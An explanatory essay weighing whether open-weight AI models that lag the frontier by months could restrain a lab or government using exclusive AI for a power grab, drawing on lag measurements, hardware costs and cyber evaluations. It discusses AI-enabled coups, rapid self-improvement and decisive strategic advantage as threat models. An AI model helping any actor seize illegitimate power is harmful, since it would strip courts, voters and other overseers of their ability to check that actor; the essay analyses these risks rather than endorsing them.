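# Whether open AI models that trail the frontier can check the leading AI actor

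## What the claim says and what the reply says

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. These are called open-weight models, or open models for short. Other developers keep the weights private and either sell access through an online service or let nobody outside use the model. These models are closed.

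For several years the most capable models have been closed, and open models have matched them after a delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the gap at about six months in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026).

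That delay could matter politically if a laboratory, or a government that controls one, begins using its exclusive AI to escape the courts, elections, competitors or foreign rivals that ordinarily restrain it. Everyone else can download models about as good as the ones it had some months ago. Could people using these weaker models still stop it?

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI system, released or not, has at a given date, and the leader is the laboratory or state that holds that system. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open model reaching it. The leader may be using a model it has shown to no one, so a lag that outsiders calculate from published models is probably too short. A power grab is the illegitimate seizure of control over a country or the world by a small group or a state, whether by military coup or by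 gradually removing checks on an elected government.

### The case for open models as a check

The idea predates the current models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that developers progress at different speeds because they have different algorithms, code, data and computing power. If they all published their code and findings promptly, only data and computing power would still set them apart. More developers would then be close to the state of the art, and it would be less likely that one of them could get far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. In slides from the same year, Bostrom (2017) tentatively estimated that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower in a secretive field and a few months ahead in an open one. The gap would reach zero only in the limiting case of complete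 openness. Elon Musk had already given a blunter version of the argument in 2015 as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone had AI, no small set of people could have "AI superpower".

Bostrom, though, was writing about a field in which researchers share the ideas and code they use to build the next system, as well as finished models. Alexander points out that people who worried about openness in 2016 expected that anyone with an open model could be their own frontier laboratory. In practice, someone who downloads an open model today can use it but generally can't improve on it the way a large laboratory can. Releasing weights therefore gives people a level of capability but very little of the means to keep up, so Bostrom's argument only partly applies.

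Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, makes the political version of the claim. In March 2026, just after the US Department of War designated Anthropic, one of the leading closed laboratories, a supply chain risk, Ball discussed the episode in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* with Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2. Ball expects citizens to depend on AI for their daily lives and for their freedom of expression. He also expects governments to want control of it, partly for legitimate security reasons and partly because people could use it to challenge those in power. In that fight, he said, "you have to have an insurance policy, and open weight is the insurance policy." He cited foreign officials he had talked with, who fear that an American president in a dispute with a country such as Brazil would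 switch off the public services there that run on American closed models.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes the case with a focus on research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work with the best systems and on what. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

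A year earlier, AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gave a similar warning about "digital feudalism", an economy in which workers, small firms and public agencies have to rent their basic tools from a handful of companies. In July 2026 many companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that relying on a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the letter was prompted by the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the American frontier. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from cheap open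 models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than its breadth suggests.

None of these people, though, quite says that models trailing the frontier can restrain a leader. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons at or near the frontier, and he concedes that it won't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. The AI Frontiers commentator treats the lag itself as the problem. OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was weaker than the closed GPT-5, which the company released two days later. The commentator objects to this practice of releasing weaker models openly while keeping frontier models closed. Ball thinks the gap has widened and is "fairly bearish" about open models for the next five years, though optimistic in the long run. He also thinks relying on open models from behind the frontier would be a bad bet for India. He can still want open models as insurance,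 but he has doubts about how much they would help and when.

A better argument for trailing models comes out of a conversation on the 80,000 Hours podcast between its host Rob Wiblin and Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-enabled coups. Wiblin observed that a power grab of this kind needs a gap between the AI that insiders can use and the AI that everyone else can use. The gap might open because one system rapidly improves itself. It might also open because a government takes over a laboratory, declares AI too dangerous for the public, and leaves everyone else with advice from models many generations out of date. Open models help most against the government's ban, since people who already hold a copy don't need the government's permission to have one. Against rapid self-improvement they help less, but they still set a floor under what the leader's opponents have. (Davidson himself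 would settle for two or three leading projects, and doesn't think the argument stretches to open release of superhuman AI.)

The claim worth testing is that even if the leader stays ahead, an opponent a few months behind is much harder to overpower than one with no comparable AI, and that this difference may be enough to make a power grab fail.

### The reply

The reply is that the months when open models lag may be the ones that matter most. The kind of power grab people fear would rely on capabilities that only the leader has so far, and models that trail the leader lack those capabilities by definition.

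This reply usually depends on Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the definition as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". No fixed level of technology is sufficient, because the same technology can be overwhelming in one setting and useless in another. Pablo's reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, gives the example of a technology that would let its owner dominate the world of the year 1000 but might achieve nothing today.

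Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that if AI progress accelerates sharply, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He reasons that months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. On this view, an open model six months behind might be far less capable than the leading model.

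Writing for Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his main fear is an authoritarian government that builds stronger AI than the United States and uses it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such models are open, and says the most dangerous one may be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security service. He was arguing against a ban on open models and wasn't discussing whether they could restrain anyone, and Anthropic's business is selling a closed model. Still, his scenario is a problem for the claim, because a release by another developer doesn't stop a state from keeping its best system to itself.

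Open models trail the frontier by definition, but whether the leader is far enough ahead to win needs separate evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point in a way that applies well to open models: very advanced AI could plausibly give a decisive advantage over competitors who have only today's AI, but not over competitors whose AI is slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds a military test. To be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligent AI would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly, which would be hard to achieve with a lead of a few months unless progress in those months is extraordinary.

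Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put rough numbers on this in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. If AI made a team with a billion-dollar budget a thousand times more productive, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At ten thousand times, it would have a modest fraction of world output. Christiano concluded that without very fast changes in capability there was little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He allowed that if the ability to do AI research suddenly went from a minor asset to most of what matters, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. His starting figure is also out of date. Konwinski puts the cost of training a single new frontier model in the billions, so a leading laboratory now needs a smaller productivity multiple than Christiano's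 team did.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage in terms of world domination, but most power grabs need much less than that, which also helps the leader. A president who wants to cancel elections has to overcome the courts, the legislature, part of the army and the public of one country. He could succeed without being able to dominate anyone abroad. Showing that open models rule out a decisive strategic advantage would therefore not show that they rule out a coup.

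### What has to be true for the claim to hold

Both positions make assumptions about facts that people can investigate, and the claim needs five of them to come out in its favour.

The least disputed condition is that the capability has to stay available. The signatories of the July letter and Amodei, who didn't sign it, agree that a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them. Governments could still restrict their use, however. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) discusses open models as a hedge for countries that might lose access to American closed ones, and notes that the hedge weakens if Washington also starts to regulate which foreign open models its companies and allies may use, since both options could then fall under the same jurisdiction.

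The capability also has to be enough for the task. Some tasks require only a fixed level of capability, however strong the leader's AI is (absolute sufficiency). For example, a hospital that needs a model to keep its records in order doesn't need a better one just because a hostile government has one. In other tasks the two sides work directly against each other, and the outcome depends on whose AI is stronger and by how much (relative advantage). Whether trailing models can check the leader depends heavily on how many of the tasks involved in resisting a power grab are of each kind.

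Whether trailing models help also depends on how their lag compares with the consolidation time, which is the time from the first open move of a power grab to the point where nobody can reverse it. Defenders begin with whatever models exist on the day the power grab starts. A model that catches up with the leader's current system half a year later is useful only if the outcome is still open by then.

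An open model can check the leading actor only if someone is able to use it. Lambert estimated offhand that running a very large open model as a full working system would take eighty nodes of specialised Nvidia chips, at a hundred thousand dollars a day, plus the expertise to set it up. Davidson notes that newer models give better answers when users spend more on computing, so two groups with identical weights can have quite different capabilities. Bostrom anticipated that when everyone has the same software, influence depends on computing power, and therefore on existing wealth and state control. Users also need some power of their own. A court or legislature with a good model can block an order, while a private citizen with the same model may only be able to see more clearly what is happening.

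Finally, developers have to keep releasing open models, because a downloaded model stays as good as it was while the frontier advances. If the last open release is six months behind and no other follows, a year later the best open model is eighteen months behind. Ball and Lambert both doubt that the companies now paying for these releases will keep doing so indefinitely.

Whether the five conditions hold can depend on the kind of power grab. If a government seizes the closed laboratories and cuts off its opponents, or a foreign country, from their services, the victims need working AI for ordinary purposes. They already have the weights, and the government's better model doesn't make their own work any harder, so the claim looks sound if they also have the computers. Amodei's secret model, used by a state to design weapons and direct drones, is a harder case. The defenders' strength matters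 only relative to the leader's, the leader chooses when to act, and the defenders would need factories and armies as well as weights. The claim looks weak in this case, unless AI from some months ago is enough to keep older deterrents working.

It is harder to tell whether trailing open models would help in Davidson's scenario of a political faction with exclusive access to AI for persuasion and strategy. The scenario could take years, so open models would have time to improve. An opposition whose AI was always half a year behind might still lose every round of manoeuvring. Or the older AI might be good enough to help the opposition recognise what the faction was doing and explain it to judges and voters who could still stop it.

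## What a release puts permanently in public hands

Anyone who treats open models as insurance is counting on them to keep working after the developer changes its mind, goes bankrupt or comes under the control of a hostile government. The files are very likely to survive these events, but it is less certain that people will be able to run them or keep improving them as the frontier advances.

### Why a developer can't take weights back

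A release is a set of files. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open release at the time. According to AMD (2026), which makes chips that can run the model, the files take up about 1.56 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive, and a one-gigabit connection can download them in about three and a half hours. Each copy is as good as the original, and whoever has one can make more or upload it to another site.

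The copy also works without the developer. To use a model, people load the weights into an inference engine, a program that takes in text and computes the response. Outsiders write and maintain several of these engines. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the open-source vLLM project when the weights came out, gives a command that starts the model on a server with eight suitable chips. A rival engine, SGLang, also supported the model at release, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) names seven cloud companies that were already using it to serve the model.

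Once a copy is on someone else's server, Moonshot can't refuse a user, alter the answers or switch the model off, as the developer of a closed model can. It can delete its download page or keep its next model private, but neither changes the files people already have.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of three models, and Microsoft announced that the largest was the best open model in its internal tests on complex tasks. A few hours later, the company deleted the release because the team had missed the required toxicity testing. Several people had already downloaded it, 404 Media reported, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. OctoAI, a company that hosts models for customers, was still inviting people to try WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it.

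Copies of a model can spread even when its developer never offers the weights to the public. The OSAI Index, which records how open AI models are, notes that the weights of Meta's original LLaMA weren't openly available but that a leaked version circulates widely. WizardLM's developers built their first model on LLaMA in 2023 and published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so people also needed a copy of LLaMA to use WizardLM.

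These cases show that a company can't undo a release by deleting its own copy. They are weaker evidence that a government couldn't undo one by searching people's hard drives or prosecuting those who share the files.

### The computers needed to run the largest models

A copy of Kimi K3 is cheap to keep but expensive to run. For the model to respond at a useful speed, its weights generally have to sit in the fast memory attached to graphics processors (GPUs). The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format. Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format that uses half a byte each, which reduces the total to about 1.4 terabytes. The files are slightly larger than that because some parts of the model stay in the bigger format and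 the compressed parts need extra numbers to scale them correctly.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights would fill nearly fifty of these cards, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing.

Kimi K3's design greatly reduces the computation needed to run the model, but not the memory. The model is divided into 896 blocks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses only 16 of them and some shared parts, which together have about 103 billion active parameters. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Even the active parameters would take up more than 50 gigabytes.

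The smallest practical setup is a single data-centre server. AMD loaded the model onto eight of its GPUs, each with nine times the memory of the gaming card, and calculated that they would have memory to spare even with a million-token text. It checked that the model could answer a set of school maths problems but made no claims about speed. On Nvidia's hardware, vLLM found that the model barely fits on one server with eight of the newest chips and needs at least sixteen of the previous generation. One user described running it on sixteen older chips (*Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*). Another suggested using the ordinary memory of second-hand servers to avoid a GPU cluster costing more than $100,000 (*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*). Ordinary memory is much slower, so this would suit someone who can wait for answers.

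The cloud company Hyperstack's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, and Lambert's offhand estimate for a very large open model was eighty nodes. These figures are compatible with AMD's single server if they refer to serving many users at once. A court could probably run a model like Kimi K3 for its clerks on one or two servers. A national health service that had lost access to American closed models would need far more, and would have to compete with other buyers for the chips.

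### What fits on a home computer

People without a server can use smaller models, which are further behind. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in August 2025, compared open models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It used two sets of difficult exam questions, a combined index from the company Artificial Analysis, and ratings based on users' votes. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the combined index in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December.

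Epoch warned that the delay in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The measurement is also old. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject through the end of October 2026, includes several newer studies of open models in general but none of consumer hardware.

The delay may have grown. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, by late 2027. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was already behind the best closed models. If Osman is right, people at home would get that capability more than a year and a half after the frontier reached it. His forecast is one practitioner's guess, and he calls it conservative, but Epoch's estimate of 6 to 12 months now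 looks like the optimistic end of the range.

### Bans and distribution sites

A government that can't delete every copy of a model can still make it a crime to possess or host one. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a small model on somebody's laptop but easier against Kimi K3, because the servers that can run it are expensive and many belong to cloud companies, which have a lot to lose by disobeying.

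A ban would also most affect people who obey the law, and many of the people who could resist a power grab work in public. Judges, journalists and opposition parties couldn't easily rely on an illegal model, even if they had a copy and a machine to run it on. Copies in other countries would remain usable. Open models therefore offer more lasting protection to a country threatened from abroad than to citizens whose own government is seizing power.

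A government could also pressure the sites where people get models, the main one being Hugging Face. More than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In that September 2026 announcement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip company had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion. He promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

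The Reuters story in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US Justice Department officials have since asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, but Huang had resigned by 12 November, so keeping his promises will be up to others. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has pledged to keep supporting open models whatever happens at Nvidia.

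Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to keep the site open, since people who run their own models buy chips. But a single dominant site makes it easier for its owner, or a government with power over the owner, to block a model. A block would matter most for new releases and for people who hadn't yet downloaded the old ones. The page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. Many of these may be repeat downloads by the same users, but clearly too many copies exist for Hugging Face to recall them by taking down the page. People who already have the files can also pass them on through other sites or on hard drives. An institution that wants a model as insurance would be wise to download it and test it on its own machines in advance.

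### What outsiders can add to old weights

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a saved model falls about another 7 points behind the frontier every six months. For comparison, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores about 10 points higher than its o1-mini, from September 2024.

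The owner of a copy can reduce this loss by training the model further. Developers usually build a model in two stages. They first train a base model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions, write code and carry out long tasks better. This second stage is called post-training. Z.ai states that *GLM-5.3* has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

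Post-training produced large gains. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark that Z.ai ran itself, GLM-5.2 scored 46.2 and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9, overtaking Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.8, which scored 58.0. On a test of professional work run by Artificial Analysis, an outside company, the rating rose from 1508 to 1769. Post-training also improved the model's cyber capability faster than Z.ai had expected.

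GLM-5.2 evidently had a lot of room for improvement after its release. If Z.ai had stopped there, another large company could at least have tried to make something like GLM-5.3. Microsoft, for example, made the biggest WizardLM-2 model by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. But an outsider with only the weights would have had to replace Z.ai's training data, its tests and the staff who had already built GLM-5.2.

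Further training needn't take enormous computing power, at least for a narrow skill. The LMSYS team trained Kimi K3 on maths problems for 12 hours using 64 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. It left the original weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of additional numbers, called an adapter. The model solved 13 of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition before the training and 23 afterwards, and the score was still rising when the run ended.

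This result is less impressive than it looks. The team cut off each answer at 4,096 tokens and counted correct solutions that ran longer as failures, so the model may have improved partly by learning to be brief. Moonshot and Nvidia also helped the team. The experiment is good evidence that people outside the developer can set up such training on a very large model, but not that they could match Z.ai's broad improvement.

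Most users don't train a released model further. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* links to 37 compressed versions and only 3 that somebody has trained further. Companies may keep others private, but the public ones suggest that outsiders mostly work on making the model easier to run.

Open models may make up for some of the missing expertise. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can train another model, and the highest score in Z.ai's table was 41.8. An institution with few AI specialists could perhaps use one open model to help improve another, though it would still need the chips and enough time to use them. For now, the organisations best placed to keep improving old weights are other AI companies, governments with their own data centres and a few well-funded research institutes. If the leader is a government, it may be able to shut down any of these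 organisations within its borders, so the work might have to continue abroad.

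## How far open models trail closed ones

People who want open models as insurance need to know how many months their AI will lag behind the leader's. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months. Some of that spread is real, because open models are closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others. Much of the rest comes from how researchers define catching up and which tests they use.

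### Starting and stopping the clock

The simplest way to measure the lag is to pick a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and count the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open model does.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. On several benchmarks, it passed score thresholds that no earlier model had reached. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, and R1 passed several of the same thresholds.

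A researcher can repeat this for many scores, such as every five percentage points on each benchmark. If R1 passes three of these scores on one benchmark and o1-preview was the first to pass each of them, the three comparisons count as one observation. Otherwise one pair of models could dominate the average.

It isn't always obvious which date to use when measuring an open model's lag, because a developer may announce the model, or sell access to it, before publishing the weights. Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reported that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. The research firm RedMonk finds that such delays are getting longer overall and that the reasons are shifting from safety to business, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Meta published Llama 2's weights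 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1. Anyone who wants a copy that nobody can withdraw has to wait for the weights, so measuring only to the announcement understates the lag for them.

The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and R1 is both a backward-looking and a forward-looking lag. Looking back from January 2025, it was the age of the closed model that the best open model had just matched. It was also how long open models would need, from September 2024, to reach o1-preview's level, though nobody knew that figure until R1 came out.

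Today's forward-looking lag is unknown for the same reason. Open models have not yet matched the newest closed models. Averaging the lags for only the recent closed models that have been matched would leave out the slow cases and make open models seem to catch up faster than they do.

Both lags would matter in a power grab. The backward-looking lag is the age of the defenders' AI on the first day, and the forward-looking lag is how long they would wait for a model as good as the leader's current one. If the frontier has just made an unusually large jump, that wait could be much longer than the lags measured in the past.

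### Why eight points can mean four months or six

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice with the ECI, its combined index. In October 2025, it plotted the highest score of any model and the highest score of an open model over time. The horizontal distance between the two lines, which is the lag, averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI reported this average as "around 3 months". The vertical distance, which is the capability gap, averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

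The gap has varied widely around the average. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap opened again when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

For its second measurement, in May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months. The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2).

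These two averages seem inconsistent. At its recent pace of about 15 points a year, the frontier takes 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months to gain 8 points, and at 14 points a year it takes nearly seven, but Epoch reports a lag of four months.

Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. A model's ECI score is an estimate that depends on which benchmark results are included. To measure how much the scores vary, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a new random selection from its results and recalculates every model's score. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

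Allowing for uncertainty in the scores could roughly halve the estimated lag of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so a direct comparison puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind at release. But the plausible ranges for the two scores mostly overlap. Suppose Kimi K2.6 wins 5% of the recalculations against Gemini 3 Pro and against OpenAI's December models, but not against Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3, released on 5 February 2026). It would then count as level with the frontier as it stood the day before Opus 4.6 came out, and its lag would be only two and a half months.

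Epoch AI finds that the average lag grows from four months to six if an open model has to score higher than the closed one, not just tie with it. This is close to what the simple arithmetic gives. Six months is more useful to a defender, who needs to know what the open model can probably do, while four months is how far behind it might be if the uncertainty in the scores all favored the open model. Counting ties also means that poor testing can make open models look closer to the frontier, because less certain scores produce more ties.

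The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Four months is well within the interval for the first measurement, and the second measurement averaged over days instead of scores.

### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, and the answers often end up in training data, which is called contamination. Developers can also train a model on many tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's questions without copying them. Both raise the model's score more than its ability to do unfamiliar work, so researchers keep some benchmarks private.

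A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, based on about 110 stopped clocks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 came out, and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark. Because the two sets have no benchmarks in common, a peculiarity of one test is unlikely to explain the growth.

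These lags are longer than Epoch's partly because of the counting method. When an open model passes several lines at once, this method also counts the lower ones, which closed models may have passed long before. For example, one of the lags counted for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, was about ten months, although the model was closer to the frontier than that. Epoch's method would use only the most recent closed model that Kimi K2.5 had matched. But the same method was used for public and private benchmarks, so it can't explain the difference between them.

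The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference in a single model. Z.ai had described the coding ability of GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was two months old at the time, so Z.ai was in effect claiming a lag of two months or less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and the new version has to pass hidden tests. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was also significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old, on a software benchmark of CAISI's own.

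On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, the same models were much closer together. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, GPT-5.5 81.0% and Opus 4.8 87.1%. Contamination is one possible reason for the smaller gap, but public benchmarks also tend to be older and easier. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 95.5%, so close to the maximum that a better model could score only slightly higher.

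CAISI's overall estimate deals with this second problem by using a method from the scoring of school exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimated each model's capability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The estimated gap between the best models depends mostly on the harder tasks, because tasks that nearly every model solves have little effect on it. On CAISI's scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it about 91% of the time.

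By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. That six-month lag matches Epoch's average under the stricter rule, although Epoch used a different set of tests.

Poor hosting could make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Researchers don't want to send their private questions to the developer of the model they are testing, so they often run open models through another company that promises not to keep the data. That company may make small setup errors that are hard to detect. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its copy worked properly. GLM-5.2 still did badly on PortBench, so hosting doesn't explain that result.

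Closed developers can also have an unfair advantage on private tests. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a private set of mathematics problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI have to send their puzzles through closed developers' services to test those developers' models. If this access raised the closed models' scores, they reached some score thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the estimated lag of 8 to 10 months is somewhat too long.

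In ordinary work, however, the lag may be longer than any benchmark shows. Benchmark designers prefer tasks with answers that a computer can check, and all developers train heavily on such tasks. The large closed laboratories have more business customers, so they probably know more about what people need outside the tests. This is mostly speculation, but an anecdote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) fits it. Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 on a set of benchmarks that the team, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, chose itself. The team still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

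### Hacking and other particular skills

Government testers have looked especially closely at cyber capability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of how well open and closed models hack. The comparison used two kinds of tests.

The first test was a set of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and the hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

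The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

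AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months comes from these results, and it fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison. On the separate tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model at hacking even when new.

If open models lag further on long attacks than on short tasks, that could matter well beyond hacking, since a lot of useful work requires carrying out a long plan. But AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer ranges than separate tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled on one hard step or lost track of the whole attack. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly better than they looked.

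For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The shorter lag in 2026 suggests that open models were catching up at hacking, and CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in this area. But both comparisons are between GLM-5.2 and a closed model from February. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match those advances.

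The next measurement, in October 2026, found a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI made up of cyber tests. It placed GLM-5.3, then the best open model on that index, level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI had used different tests, so the longer figure doesn't prove that the lag had grown since July. It is what we would expect, though, if open models had kept improving but hadn't yet matched the advances of April.

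Open models lag by a similar amount in at least one very different skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The test is small, with only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, but developers are unlikely to have trained for it.

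### Whether open models are catching up

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up with closed ones in each new era of language models. They define three eras, choose different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model. In the second era, which began with o1-preview, this took 8.5 months. In the third, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 matched it after 4.8 months.

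The lag for o1-preview is twice the 4.3 months in the example above, which used the same closed model, because the two measurements have different end dates. R1 matched o1-preview on particular scores in January 2025, but it was still 12.1 points behind on the average of the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version of R1 in May. Both end dates are valid, since an institution that needed a model for one task could have switched in January, while one that needed a full replacement for o1-preview would have had to wait until May.

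The halving is less certain than the individual measurements because there are only three eras, and someone has to decide when each one starts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the third era's benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. If the era had started with GPT-5.2, the time to catch up would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, well short of halving. Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean matching the newest one. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 120 days in the second, so they had released several newer models by the time an open model matched Opus 4.5.

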